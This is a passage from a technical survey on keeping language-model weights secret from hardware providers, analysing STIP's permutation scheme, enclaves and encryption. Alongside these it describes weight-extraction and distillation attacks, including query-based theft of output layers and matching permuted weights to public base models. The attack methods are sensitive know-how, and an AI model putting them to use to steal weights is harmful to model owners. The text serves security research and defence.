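# Keeping model weights secret from the company that runs the hardware: permutation, masking, secret sharing and encryption

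## What the owner must hide, from whom, and what counts as recovering it

A modern language model consists of a fairly standard program and billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs become useful. The program is often public, but the weights are expensive to produce, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company that serves its model from rented servers normally loads the weights into the servers' memory, where the firm that operates the hardware can in principle read them. Several techniques aim to let the servers compute the model's answers without revealing the weights. Some shuffle or disguise the weights before sending them to the servers. Some withhold part of the weights, or split the numbers among servers controlled by different parties. Others keep the weights encrypted, either throughout the computation or until a chip has proved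 which software it is running.

### Owner, provider and user

The owner trained or fine-tuned the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The provider operates the hardware that runs the model. The user sends inputs, usually text, and receives outputs.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, who presented the *STIP* system at the NDSS security conference in 2026, arrived at this division from two services of their own. One is a chatbot for campus security at the University of Science and Technology of China, with a few hundred users. The other is an in-car assistant built with the carmaker NIO, which has to serve hundreds of thousands of users. For both, they fine-tuned openly published weights on data they had collected. Their own machines could handle a limited period of training but not serving users for as long as the products ran, so they turned to cloud platforms.

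Much larger firms also rent hardware. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among the companies that give up physical control of it. The paper also explains why serving exposes weights more than training does. During training, the weights change constantly and stay on a few tightly managed clusters, whereas finished weights sit unchanged on many rented machines through millions of requests. *CloakLM* assumes that the owner can trust its own rented virtual machine and that the attacker is outside it, such as another tenant or someone with physical access to the GPU's memory. Most weight-hiding schemes assume a stronger attacker, a provider that can read anything on the machine outside some small protected area.

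The provider and the user can also be the same party. When a company ships a model to run on its customers' phones or laptops, each customer controls the hardware and can also query the model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this case.

The usual assumption is that the provider is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol correctly but tries to learn secrets from everything it sees. A second usual assumption is that parties do not collude by pooling what they hold. Yuan and colleagues assume this of the owner and the provider, which protects the user, whose prompts the two could otherwise read together. An owner has no motive to help steal its own weights, so the collusion that threatens them is between the provider and a user. This is hard to rule out because the provider can open a user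 account itself. Yuan and colleagues add a hardware-protected component for that case.

Security papers also differ on who the attacker is. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies and found that work on cryptographic inference assumes a curious provider, while work on model stealing assumes a malicious user and treats the provider as the victim. In the model-stealing papers, the owner and provider are the same company, so a defence that works there may give no protection against a separate company that runs the hardware.

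### Where the weights sit in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a row of d numbers. A text of n tokens becomes an n × d matrix x, which passes through L layers of identical shape, each with its own weights. One layer computes the following, in the notation of Yuan and colleagues.

| Step | Computation | Weights it uses |
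|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value projections | Q = xW_q, K = xW_k, V = xW_v | W_q, W_k, W_v, each d × d |
| Attention | A = SoftMax(QKᵀ/√k + M) | none |
| Output projection | u = AVW_o | W_o, d × d |
| Add and normalize | v = LayerNorm(u + x; γ₁, β₁) | γ₁, β₁, d numbers each |
| Feed-forward | z = ReLU(vW₁)W₂ | W₁, d × m, and W₂, m × d |
| Add and normalize | y = LayerNorm(z + v; γ₂, β₂) | γ₂, β₂, d numbers each |

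The entries of QKᵀ measure how relevant each token is to each other token. SoftMax turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to one, and the matrix M keeps each token from using later tokens. The architecture fixes the constants k and m. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. LayerNorm gives every row the same mean and spread, then multiplies by γ and adds β. After the last layer, a classifier computes o = yW_c, which gives one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Real models split attention into several heads that work in parallel on narrower slices. Many newer ones use RMSNorm, which only divides each row by its root mean square before applying γ, and SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward step with a third matrix.

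Zhou, Li and colleagues sort these operations by whether they use proprietary weights and whether they account for most of the computation. Multiplications by the W matrices do both. The token-to-token products of attention require a lot of computation for long texts but contain no weights, and the remaining steps require little. In a layer with d = 4096 and m = 4d, the six matrices hold about 201 million weights, and the four normalization vectors hold 16,384. An owner could easily run the normalization on its own machine, but it most needs to outsource the matrix multiplications, which use nearly all the secret weights.

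### Ways to hide a matrix

A permutation matrix has exactly one 1 in each row and column and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying another matrix by it reorders that matrix's rows or columns. The owner hands over the reordered weights and keeps the order secret. Undoing the reordering takes almost no computation.

A mask is a matrix R of random or structured numbers that the owner adds to a secret matrix W. The provider computes X(W + R), and someone who knows R subtracts XR to get XW. Zhou, Li and colleagues point out that with a dense random R, computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so outsourcing the multiplication saves no work. Practical masks therefore have some structure that makes XR easier to compute, and an attacker can look for that structure.

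Secret sharing splits each number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives them to different servers. For example, the weight 37 might be split into 81 and 56, which add up to 137, or 37 modulo 100. Neither share reveals anything about the weight on its own, but the two servers can still do arithmetic on it together.

Homomorphic encryption lets the provider add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Only the key holder can read the result.

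An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read. Before sending secrets there, the owner can ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which hardware and software are running.

### Exact weights, functional copies and surrogates

Whether any of these methods works depends on what the attacker has to obtain. Exact recovery of the weights is the wrong standard, as a very small example shows.

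Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, which computes ReLU(xW₁)W₂, just like the feed-forward step above:

```
W₁ = [  3   1 ]        W₂ = [ 5 ]
     [ -1   2 ]             [ 2 ]
```

For the input x = (1, 2), the first hidden unit gets 3·1 − 1·2 = 1 and the second gets 1·1 + 2·2 = 5. The output is 5·1 + 2·5 = 15. Now swap the two hidden units, which means swapping the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂:

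```
W₁′ = [ 1   3 ]        W₂′ = [ 2 ]
      [ 2  -1 ]              [ 5 ]
```

The hidden units now hold 5 and 1, and the output is 2·5 + 5·1 = 15. With the input (1, 4), the original hidden units get −1 and 9, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is 18. The swapped network also gives 18. All six entries of the matrices have changed, but the two networks give the same output for every input. In general, for any permutation matrix π, the pair W₁π and πᵀW₂ computes the same function as W₁ and W₂, because ReLU acts on each unit separately and ππᵀ is the identity. Rescaling the weights, by multiplying the first column of W₁ by 10 and dividing the first row of W₂ by 10, also leaves the output at 15.

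Cryptanalysts therefore try to recover a functionally equivalent network instead of the original parameters. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines two networks as functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and cites permutation as a reason for this goal. The weights of such an equivalent network are called a functional copy here.

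Attention leaves even more freedom to change the weights without changing the function. Within one head, the scores depend on W_q and W_k only through the product W_qW_kᵀ, so replacing W_q with W_qP and W_k with W_k(P⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix P, leaves them unchanged. A similar exchange works between W_v and W_o. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) conclude that queries can never identify these raw matrices, only the products in which they occur. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes another symmetry, which spans the whole model, for transformers with RMSNorm whose γ factors have been merged into the neighbouring matrices. Rotating the vectors that pass between layers, and every adjoining matrix to match, leaves the function unchanged because rotation preserves length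 and RMSNorm's scaling depends only on length.

A defence that protects only the exact values of the weights may protect very little. A provider that holds a permuted model already has something close to a functional copy, and mainly lacks the order in which to feed in the inputs and read the outputs. Yuan and colleagues use the term "model functionality leakage" for the risk that a cloud platform acquires the capabilities of a user's model and runs it for its own purposes.

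An attacker may settle for less than a functional copy, such as a surrogate model that performs about as well as the original without matching its weights. A surrogate is often enough for a competitor who wants to sell the same service. *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates the extraction of functionality, which yields a surrogate, from the extraction of internal components such as weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between accuracy, where the stolen model matches the target's performance on a particular kind of data, and fidelity, where it agrees with the target on all inputs. Zhou, Li and colleagues formalize the weaker goal as a game that the attacker wins if the surrogate's accuracy on a test set is within δ of the original's. If the original scores 90 percent and δ is two points, the attacker wins with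 any model that scores at least 88 percent.

### The head start from a public base model

The owners in Yuan and colleagues' two examples fine-tuned a public base model, which the provider can also download. Identifying the base is usually easy. Zhou, Li and colleagues assume an attacker can do this with standard fingerprinting methods, and Zhou, Luo and colleagues report that one such tool, LLMmap, distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy after eight interactions.

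Fine-tuning typically changes the weights only slightly. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this lets an attacker undo a secret reordering, because corresponding weight vectors in the public and private models often point in nearly the same direction, and neither reordering nor rescaling changes a vector's direction.

Suppose the toy network's W₁ is public, with hidden-unit vectors (3, −1) and (1, 2). The owner fine-tunes them to (3.1, −0.9) and (0.9, 2.1), swaps them, doubles one and halves the other, so the provider receives (1.8, 4.2) and (1.55, −0.45). The provider then computes the cosine of the angle between each received vector and each public one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The first received vector has a cosine of 0.998 with (1, 2) and 0.08 with (3, −1). The second has a cosine of 0.999 with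 (3, −1) and 0.18 with (1, 2), so the provider can tell that the owner swapped the two units. Real weight vectors have thousands of coordinates, and unrelated vectors with that many coordinates are nearly always close to perpendicular, so correct matches stand out even more clearly.

The public base model also reduces how much an attacker has to recover. The attacker can fill in any missing weights from the base and then repair the model with a little training. In Zhou, Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has labelled data amounting to less than 1 percent of the original training set, collected by querying the deployed model. An owner who trained from scratch and published nothing gives the attacker no public weights to use. A scheme that looks strong on such a model may still fail on a fine-tuned one, and most small owners have fine-tuned models.

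### What a claim of security can mean

Papers in this field call quite different things secure.

The strongest claim is that the weights stay secret even against unlimited computation. Every weight from 0 to 99 is consistent with the share 81 from the earlier example, each paired with exactly one possible second share, so no amount of computation can narrow the choice. This holds only if the random numbers are uniform over the whole range, the servers don't pool their shares, and no random number is used twice. If two weights are hidden by the same mask, subtracting one masked weight from the other cancels the mask and leaves the difference between the weights.

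Most practical cryptography offers a weaker guarantee, a proof that breaking the scheme would also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. A common choice is Learning with Errors (LWE), in which the attacker must find a secret vector s from many random vectors a, each given with a number b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e mod q. Here ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, e is a small random error and q is a fixed integer. Without the errors, ordinary linear algebra would find s. The reduction modulo q also matters. Liu and colleagues cite a result that least-squares regression efficiently solves the version without it under mild conditions.

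A proof of this sort must turn an arbitrary LWE problem into a valid instance of the scheme, so that anyone able to recover the weights could also solve LWE. Liu and colleagues checked such a claim for ArrowCloak, a method of disguising weights. Its designers had argued in the wrong direction, by rewriting ArrowCloak's own equations to look like LWE. That suggests that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, but leaves open whether there is a much easier way to break it. Liu and colleagues also note that a faulty argument does not make a scheme breakable, and it took a separate attack to show that ArrowCloak could be broken.

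The remaining claim is that a scheme withstood the attacks its designers tried. Zhou, Li and colleagues find that defences which disguise weights for use outside an enclave are "largely heuristic", because their designers show that a few obvious attacks fail and then declare the result secure. They acknowledge that they tested their own defence against their existing attack without adapting the attack to it, and they do not claim universal security. Jain and colleagues likewise give their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". An astronomically large number of possible permutations does not give a scheme a stronger claim, because it rules out only blind guessing. A statistical bound on leakage may not give it one either. *STIP* limits how strongly shuffled user data can correlate with the original data, which the paper acknowledges is weaker than cryptographic secrecy, and this bound does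 not limit what a provider can work out about the weights.

Tested resistance can still be worth having if capable people have tried hard to break the scheme with every advantage a real provider would have, including the public base model.

### What the answers give away

Even if a scheme hides the weights perfectly, users still receive answers that depend on them. Anyone who can query the model can train another model on those answers. This technique is called distillation, and AI companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

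This now happens on an industrial scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax drew over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could produce. A September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI and puts the total at billions of tokens. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published the same month, describes operators who manipulated the model's interactions to get at reasoning that is normally hidden, without breaking encryption or compromising a database.

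Sources disagree about how good a surrogate this produces. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite a study by Gudibande and colleagues in which imitation models mostly learned style and rarely factual knowledge or capability. That study predates the campaigns, however, and the three agencies now call distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy. The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, measures that have little to do with hiding weights. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent.

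An attacker can also recover actual weights through queries. In the best-known case, from 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted the output layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. The attack works because the vocabulary is much larger than d. A model may return 100,000 scores per query, but it computes them all from d hidden numbers, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same d rows of W_c. Once an attacker has collected enough lists, each new one is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The attacker finds d by counting the lists collected before this happens, which gives 1024 for ada and 2048 for babbage. A standard matrix factorization then yields W_c up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for a transformer of the usual design, no attack can do better than recovery up to some symmetry of this kind.

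OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it also let users add a bias to tokens of their choice, which was enough to reconstruct the rest of the scores. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, and they estimated that recovering the whole output layer would cost under $2,000. The output layer is a small part of a model. In a model with 7 billion weights, a vocabulary of 32,000 and d = 4096, it contains just under 2 percent of the weights.

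OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, and the attack no longer works where providers have removed the bias option. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tested what a user can still infer about a model's architecture from only the log-probability of the token it produced and the response time. On 32 open models, they estimated the hidden dimension with an average error of 23 percent. For models above three billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size came within about 53 percent. They recovered no weights, and for models with billions of parameters the method needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million.

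A separate line of research uses cryptanalysis to recover weights with carefully chosen inputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) traces this work from small fully connected ReLU networks, where the attacker searches for inputs at which a single hidden unit switches on, to a ReLU network with 1.2 million parameters. In 2025 the research still dealt with such plain networks. In 2026 it extended to parts of a transformer, and in December Zheng and colleagues extracted a complete block, with attention, two RMSNorm steps and a feed-forward network. On their largest target, which had 1,049,088 parameters, the attack used 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter. The recovered block's outputs differed from the true ones by less than 1 percent, even when the target computed in the coarse 16-bit format BF16.

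In 2024 Carlini and colleagues listed the reasons why earlier attacks of this type could not work on production models. The list included attention, normalization, activations other than ReLU and low numerical precision, and Zheng and colleagues have now dealt with each of these for a single block. Two of the listed obstacles remain. Commercial interfaces accept tokens, whereas the attack feeds in arbitrary real-valued vectors and reads the block's entire output vector. Production models are also much larger. The layer with 201 million weights described earlier is nearly two hundred times the size of Zheng and colleagues' block, and a model stacks dozens of such layers. An ordinary customer has far less access than this attack needs. A provider that exchanges intermediate vectors with layers held by the owner or an enclave is much closer to having that access, especially if it stops being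 semi-honest and chooses the vectors it sends.

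## STIP: running a permuted copy of the model

A provider can run a reordered model as easily as the original if someone else reorders the inputs to match and restores the order of the outputs. In STIP (Secure Transformer Inference Protocol), the user does both. *Secure Transformer Inference* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) first proposed the protocol, with a single secret permutation for the whole model. The version that Yuan and colleagues presented at NDSS in 2026 adds three permutations in every layer and an optional enclave.

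### Reordering the weights

The owner draws a random permutation matrix π for the d numbers that pass from layer to layer, and another, π_c, for the vocabulary entries. For each layer, it then draws π₁ for the queries and keys, π₂ for the values and π₃ for the hidden units of the feed-forward step. It uses these matrices to compute a new set of weights.

| Original weights | What the provider receives |
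|---|---|
| W_q and W_k | πᵀW_qπ₁ and πᵀW_kπ₁ |
| W_v | πᵀW_vπ₂ |
| W_o | π₂ᵀW_oπ |
| W₁ | πᵀW₁π₃ |
| W₂ | π₃ᵀW₂π |
| every γ and β | γπ and βπ |
| W_c | πᵀW_cπ_c |

The owner keeps the three permutations of each layer to itself. Registered users get π, π_c and the embedding table, which turns each token into its row of d numbers. For each prompt, a user looks up the rows to form x, reorders the columns with π and sends the result, xπ. The provider runs the reordered model with its usual software and returns the scores in the order given by π_c. The user undoes π_c, picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

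The permutations cancel because ππᵀ is the identity. The provider's queries are (xπ)(πᵀW_qπ₁) = xW_qπ₁ = Qπ₁, and its keys are Kπ₁. Multiplying the queries by the transposed keys gives Qπ₁π₁ᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ, the true attention scores. The values are Vπ₂, and multiplying by π₂ᵀW_oπ removes π₂ and puts the result in the order of π, so it can be added to xπ. LayerNorm uses only the mean and spread of each row, which don't depend on the order, and γ and β are already in the order of π. Between W₁ and W₂, π₃ cancels just as the swap of hidden units did in the toy network. Every layer therefore takes its input and returns its output in the order of π. Yuan and colleagues prove that F_θ′(xπ)π_cᵀ = F_θ(x), where F_θ is the original model and F_θ′ is the reordered one.

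Take one token with x = (1, 2, 3) and these weights:

```
W_q = [ 1  0  2 ]        W_k = [ 2  1  0 ]
      [ 0  1  1 ]              [ 0  1  1 ]
      [ 2  1  0 ]              [ 0  0  1 ]
```

The query is (7, 5, 4), the key is (2, 3, 5), and the score is 7·2 + 5·3 + 4·5 = 49. Now let π move the third number to the front, so that xπ = (3, 1, 2), and let π₁ swap the first two numbers. The owner moves the third row of each matrix to the top and then swaps the first two columns:

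```
W_q′ = [ 1  2  0 ]       W_k′ = [ 0  0  1 ]
       [ 0  1  2 ]              [ 1  2  0 ]
       [ 1  0  1 ]              [ 1  0  1 ]
```

The provider gets the query (5, 7, 4) and the key (3, 2, 5) from (3, 1, 2), and the score is again 15 + 14 + 20 = 49.

The last step works in the same way. Suppose that the final layer gives y = (2, 0, 1), that the vocabulary has three words, and that π_c reverses their order:

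```
W_c = [ 1  0  3 ]        W_c′ = [ 1  4  0 ]
      [ 2  1  0 ]               [ 3  0  1 ]
      [ 0  4  1 ]               [ 0  1  2 ]
```

The true scores are yW_c = (2, 4, 7). The provider holds yπ = (1, 2, 0) and computes (7, 4, 2). The user reverses this to get (2, 4, 7) and picks the third word. The provider can see that its first score is the highest, but not which word that score belongs to.

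STIP reorders the columns of x but keeps the tokens in order. Shuffling the tokens would also require shuffling the mask M, and because M is publicly known, the provider could work out the permutation from the shuffled mask.

Newer models have a similar problem with π₁. LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key in fixed pairs of coordinates, as *CommVQ* (2025) describes, and each pair within a head turns through its own angle. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) shows, for a different defence, that a secret matrix applied to queries and keys must commute with this rotation. Among permutations, only reorderings of whole attention heads do. Reordering the angles to match would reveal π₁, because the angles are public. STIP's equivalence proof covers the original transformer, which has no such rotation, and its sample code omits the inner permutations for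 simplicity. The printed rule for LLaMA's gated feed-forward step also contains an error, which the owner can easily correct. That step multiplies the outputs of two matrices entry by entry, so both need the same π₃, but the rule applies it to only one.

### Speed

Yuan and colleagues tested six families of models, from 4 million to 70 billion parameters, on 10,000 samples each. The reordered model's top prediction matched the original's every time, though floating-point rounding caused tiny numerical differences. The user's device has to hold the embedding table, which takes 903 MiB for LLaMA2-70B.

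STIP hardly changes the provider's work, but it slows text generation. Only the user can turn the scores into a token and embed it, so every new token needs a round trip between the user and the provider. With LLaMA2-7B, each token took about 12 milliseconds on an unprotected cloud server, 30 with STIP over a wired connection and 510 with STIP over a slow wireless one.

The production test used a proprietary model with 70 billion parameters in a chatbot that answers questions about private documents. Over three months, the chatbot processed more than 100 million tokens on rented A100 servers. It averaged 105 milliseconds per token, 12 percent slower than the same service without protection. Yuan and colleagues don't say whether the enclave was active. They report no privacy incidents, but this is weak evidence that the weights stayed secret, because a provider could copy them from memory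 without anyone noticing.

STIP appears to be much faster than cryptographic systems. CipherGPT, which combines homomorphic encryption with two-party computation, needs about 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to generate one token with GPT-2, while STIP exchanges about 13 MiB for one pass through the smallest GPT-2 model. Yuan and colleagues calculate that STIP processes 1.1 million times as many LLaMA2-7B tokens per second as PUMA, which secret-shares the weights among servers and takes about five minutes per token. Part of this ratio comes from measuring STIP on batches of 100 inputs with 100 tokens each. The labels on their chart are ten times higher, but the underlying rates of 3,738 tokens per second for STIP and 0.0033 for PUMA are consistent with the figure in the text.

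These systems solve different problems, and Yuan and colleagues offer the comparison "just for reference". In a two-party protocol such as CipherGPT, the owner runs the server and holds its own weights in plain form. The protocol hides the user's prompt from the owner and the weights from the user, but it isn't designed to protect the owner from a hired provider. The cryptographic systems also have security proofs under stated assumptions, while STIP has no comparable proof for the weights. The comparison shows that reordering adds almost no overhead and that the cryptographic systems tested were far too slow for a chatbot. It doesn't show how much overhead is needed to match the cryptographic systems' protection, because STIP doesn't match it.

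### Counting permutations

In the 2023 version, Yuan and colleagues argue that STIP is secure because the provider has only a 1/d! chance of guessing π. For d = 4096, d! has about 13,000 digits. The NDSS version keeps this argument and adds that the inner permutations give (d!)³ᴸ possibilities for the weights of a model with L layers.

These odds apply to an attacker who can only test complete permutations. But a permutation consists of d separate placements, and an attacker who can recognize a correct placement on its own needs at most d² comparisons, about 17 million for d = 4096. Similarly, a substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, roughly 4 × 10²⁶, but people solve these ciphers by hand because they can work out one letter at a time. Even when the placements have to be judged together, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching two lists, finds the best of all d! matchings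 in roughly d³ steps, about 70 billion here, which an ordinary computer can manage.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this algorithm to a related family of systems, in which the user's device computes the nonlinear steps and sees the model's intermediate numbers in a freshly shuffled order for each query. The designers of those systems also relied on the factorial odds against guessing the order. The attacker sends queries that produce almost the same intermediate numbers, matches the closest values to put all the shuffled lists into one common order, and then solves linear equations for the weights. On GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, the attack cost about one dollar. The recovered weights differed from the real ones by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², apart from a reordering of rows and columns that does not change what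 the model computes.

This attack doesn't work against STIP, because a STIP user sees only the final scores. Kim and Lee (2026) broke another shuffling scheme in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, but excluded STIP from their result for the same reason. Both attacks are still relevant to STIP, because they show that a factorial number of orderings gave those systems no protection once the attacker had something to match.

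### Low correlation

Yuan and colleagues offer low distance correlation as statistical evidence. This measure of dependence is zero for unrelated quantities and one for perfectly related ones. It averaged 0.062 between the original and permuted weights of GPT2-1.5B, compared with 0.76 when they multiplied the weights by random factors instead. For embeddings, it fell from 0.14 at d = 128 to 0.017 at d = 8192.

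The printed formula, one minus the ordinary correlation coefficient, can't have produced these values, because that formula gives a value near one for unrelated lists. The values are still plausible. Chance correlation between unrelated lists shrinks with the square root of their length, so a 64-fold increase in d should reduce it about eightfold, as it did. The measurements therefore confirm that a shuffled list no longer resembles the original position by position.

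Low correlation has little bearing on whether someone can restore the order. If you shuffle the numbers from 1 to 1000, the result has almost no correlation with the original list, but anyone can recover the original by sorting. Yuan and colleagues derive an upper bound on correlation for users' data. They describe it as a worst case, but it compares only averages over random matrices.

### What a registered user can give the provider

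The inner permutations are meant to prevent a known-plaintext attack, in which the attacker has both the original and the disguised form of some data. In the 2023 design, π alone protected every matrix. A provider that learned a single x and its xπ could match the columns, work out π and restore all the weights. The provider might obtain such a pair without a user's help. Kim and Lee cite work by Thomas and colleagues that recovered users' prompts from STIP.

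A provider that learns π can turn πᵀW_qπ₁ into W_qπ₁. This puts the rows back in order, but the inner permutation π₁ still shuffles the columns. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the weights resist a known-plaintext attack, even from a provider that poses as a user.

This is true of the exact weight matrices, but the provider can run the reordered model without ever undoing π₁, π₂ or π₃. It lacks only the embedding table, π and π_c, and every registered user has all three. A provider that opens a user account, or persuades one user to share, has a complete working copy of the model. The copy's answers are exactly as good as those of the owner's model, and the provider can sell them or fine-tune the copy further.

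Yuan and colleagues concede this. In their earlier test, a permuted GPT2-1.5B answered a prompt with meaningless words, which is what a provider gets without the user's pieces. They don't regard the embedding table as sensitive, partly because they believe OpenAI has released its own. For this they cite tiktoken, OpenAI's software for splitting text into tokens, which contains no embedding weights.

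They also suggest changing the permutations regularly and giving different groups of users differently permuted copies. The production service kept ten versions. This limits how many other users' prompts a provider can read after obtaining one π, but it doesn't make the owner's weights any safer, because each version is a complete model.

### The enclave and its random scaling

When the provider and the user are the same party, Yuan and colleagues move four small operations into an enclave that the owner controls: the embedding step, the first layer's masking and SoftMax, the last layer's final normalization, and the restoration of the output. The attacker then no longer receives the embedding table or the permutations. All the layers' large matrices stay outside the enclave on the provider's GPU, in permuted form.

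The enclave also draws a random diagonal matrix α for every query. Multiplying by α on the left scales each token's row by its own random number, so the GPU receives αxπ. If the random number is 5, the row (3, 1, 2) from the example becomes (15, 5, 10). The attention score between tokens i and j is then multiplied by αᵢαⱼ. The enclave divides by both numbers, applies SoftMax and scales the result so that the layer's output is also scaled by α. In the original transformer layout, the next LayerNorm removes α, since the mean and spread of (15, 5, 10) are both five times those of (3, 1, 2). The last normalization runs inside the enclave and multiplies by α again to disguise the output. Finally, the enclave divides out α and undoes π_c. A second theorem shows that the answers remain exact.

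Confining the enclave to the first and last layers keeps it cheap. These are the times for a run of 10 × 100 tokens.

| Model | No enclave | First and last layers | Every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-1.5B | 0.98 s | 1.03 s | 2.26 s |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1.81 s | 1.96 s | 3.38 s |
| LLaMA2-70B | 8.64 s | 9.45 s | 31.32 s |

On the largest model, the added time is 9.4 percent, whereas using an enclave in every layer makes the model 3.6 times slower. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the protection now depends on the enclave, and that attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by observing timing and memory-access patterns.

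They tested the design against two attacks on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using text from Wikipedia. In the extraction test, the attacker trained a linear model to predict the transformed embedding from the original one. The attack succeeded quickly against permutation alone and made slow progress against a fixed α. When α changed with each query, the error went up and down without improving.

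The extraction test leaves out an easy countermeasure, which is to divide every row by its length. α changes the length of each row but not its direction, so (15, 5, 10) and (6, 2, 4) both reduce to the proportions 3 : 1 : 2. The attacker therefore gets the same result each time, up to sign, and can learn from it. Yuan and colleagues recognize that angles are unchanged, but argue that the attacker can't exploit this without seeing x. A provider with a user account may not need x. It could type in each token of the vocabulary, record the direction of the row that reaches its GPU and build a permuted embedding table with one unknown length per token. It wouldn't have to find π either, because the layers on its GPU take permuted inputs. It would still lack the last normalization weights and the output order, and nobody has demonstrated the attack, so this is a reason to doubt the test but doesn't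 prove that STIP is broken.

In the fine-tuning test, the attacker tried to repair the permuted model by training it. The test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model's prediction is spread across, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity on the test text |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 31 |
| Same architecture, trained from scratch | 538 |
| Permuted model, all weights trained | 1,028 |
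| Permuted model, only an added linear layer trained | 11,640 |

Permuted versions of an already fine-tuned GPT-2 gave similar results. An attacker who knows nothing about π is therefore better off starting from random weights than training the permuted ones. A linear layer that reproduced π would have undone the input shuffle completely, but training didn't find it. The training loss was 10.23, close to the 10.8 that comes from guessing uniformly at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The experiment shows that ordinary training is a poor way to search for a permutation, but not how well a matching algorithm would do.

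### The missing test with a public base model

Neither test let the attacker match the permuted weights against a public model. GPT-2 is public, and both services that motivated STIP run models fine-tuned from open weights. Yuan and colleagues exclude known-plaintext attacks on the weights because an owner whose weights have already leaked has nothing left to protect. A fine-tuned model is only partly leaked, since its exact weights are secret but a close approximation is available for download.

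Nobody appears to have published an attack that recovers weights from STIP itself. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, argue that its security "collapses" for open models because the provider can solve W′ = πᵀW for π. They report no experiment, and their equation describes the older design with one permutation. Their argument is also about keeping users' prompts private, since the owner of a fully public model has no weights to hide.

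The weights of a fine-tuned model are probably at risk, judging from how STIP works. STIP reorders every γ vector in the model with the same permutation, π. In LLaMA2-7B, the layers contain 64 such vectors, so each of the 4,096 positions has a signature of 64 numbers that the reordering leaves intact. Fine-tuning usually changes these numbers little, and some methods don't change them at all, so the provider could find π by comparing the signatures with those of the public base model. It could then find the remaining permutations by matching columns that point in similar directions, as Zhou and colleagues do against weights disguised in other ways. It could use the public embedding table in place of the private one. The provider would then have a close approximation of the fine-tuned model, and it wouldn't need a user account to get it.

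The enclave probably wouldn't prevent this. α scales the data passing through the model, but the permuted matrices on the GPU stay the same from query to query. Besides the permutations, the enclave keeps secret the embedding table and the last layer's final normalization weights, but the public base model contains approximate versions of both.

Several published results make the inference more plausible. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes how to detect whether two language models share an origin, using the Hungarian algorithm to find permutations between their weights. Kim and Lee showed that fine-tuned vision models can be traced to their parents by the lengths of their weight columns. Reordering the rows doesn't change these lengths, and reordering the columns only shuffles the list. By this measure, the distance from a fine-tuned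 ResNet-50 to its parent was 1.38, compared with about 1,106 to a separately trained ResNet-50. A provider could apply the same measure to STIP's permuted matrices to find out which base model the owner used.

*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) also provides some evidence in the other direction. Attacks that aligned a disguised model's weights with known ones recovered fewer input tokens as fine-tuning continued, until they did little better than chance. That scheme disguises weights with orthogonal transformations, such as rotations, which can vary continuously. Fine-tuning should protect permutations less, because a small change in a weight vector usually leaves its nearest match the same, whereas a slightly wrong estimate of a rotation disturbs every coordinate. A small experiment on a fine-tuned LLaMA model protected by STIP could test this directly.

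## ArrowCloak and its predecessors: disguised weights with a small enclave

A provider that obtains one STIP user's permutations can run the whole model on its own. Related systems try to prevent this by placing an enclave next to the GPU. The enclave holds all the secrets, and the GPU depends on it at every layer. Researchers have repeatedly used public base models to attack these systems, but they haven't tested STIP this way.

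### How the enclave and the GPU divide the work

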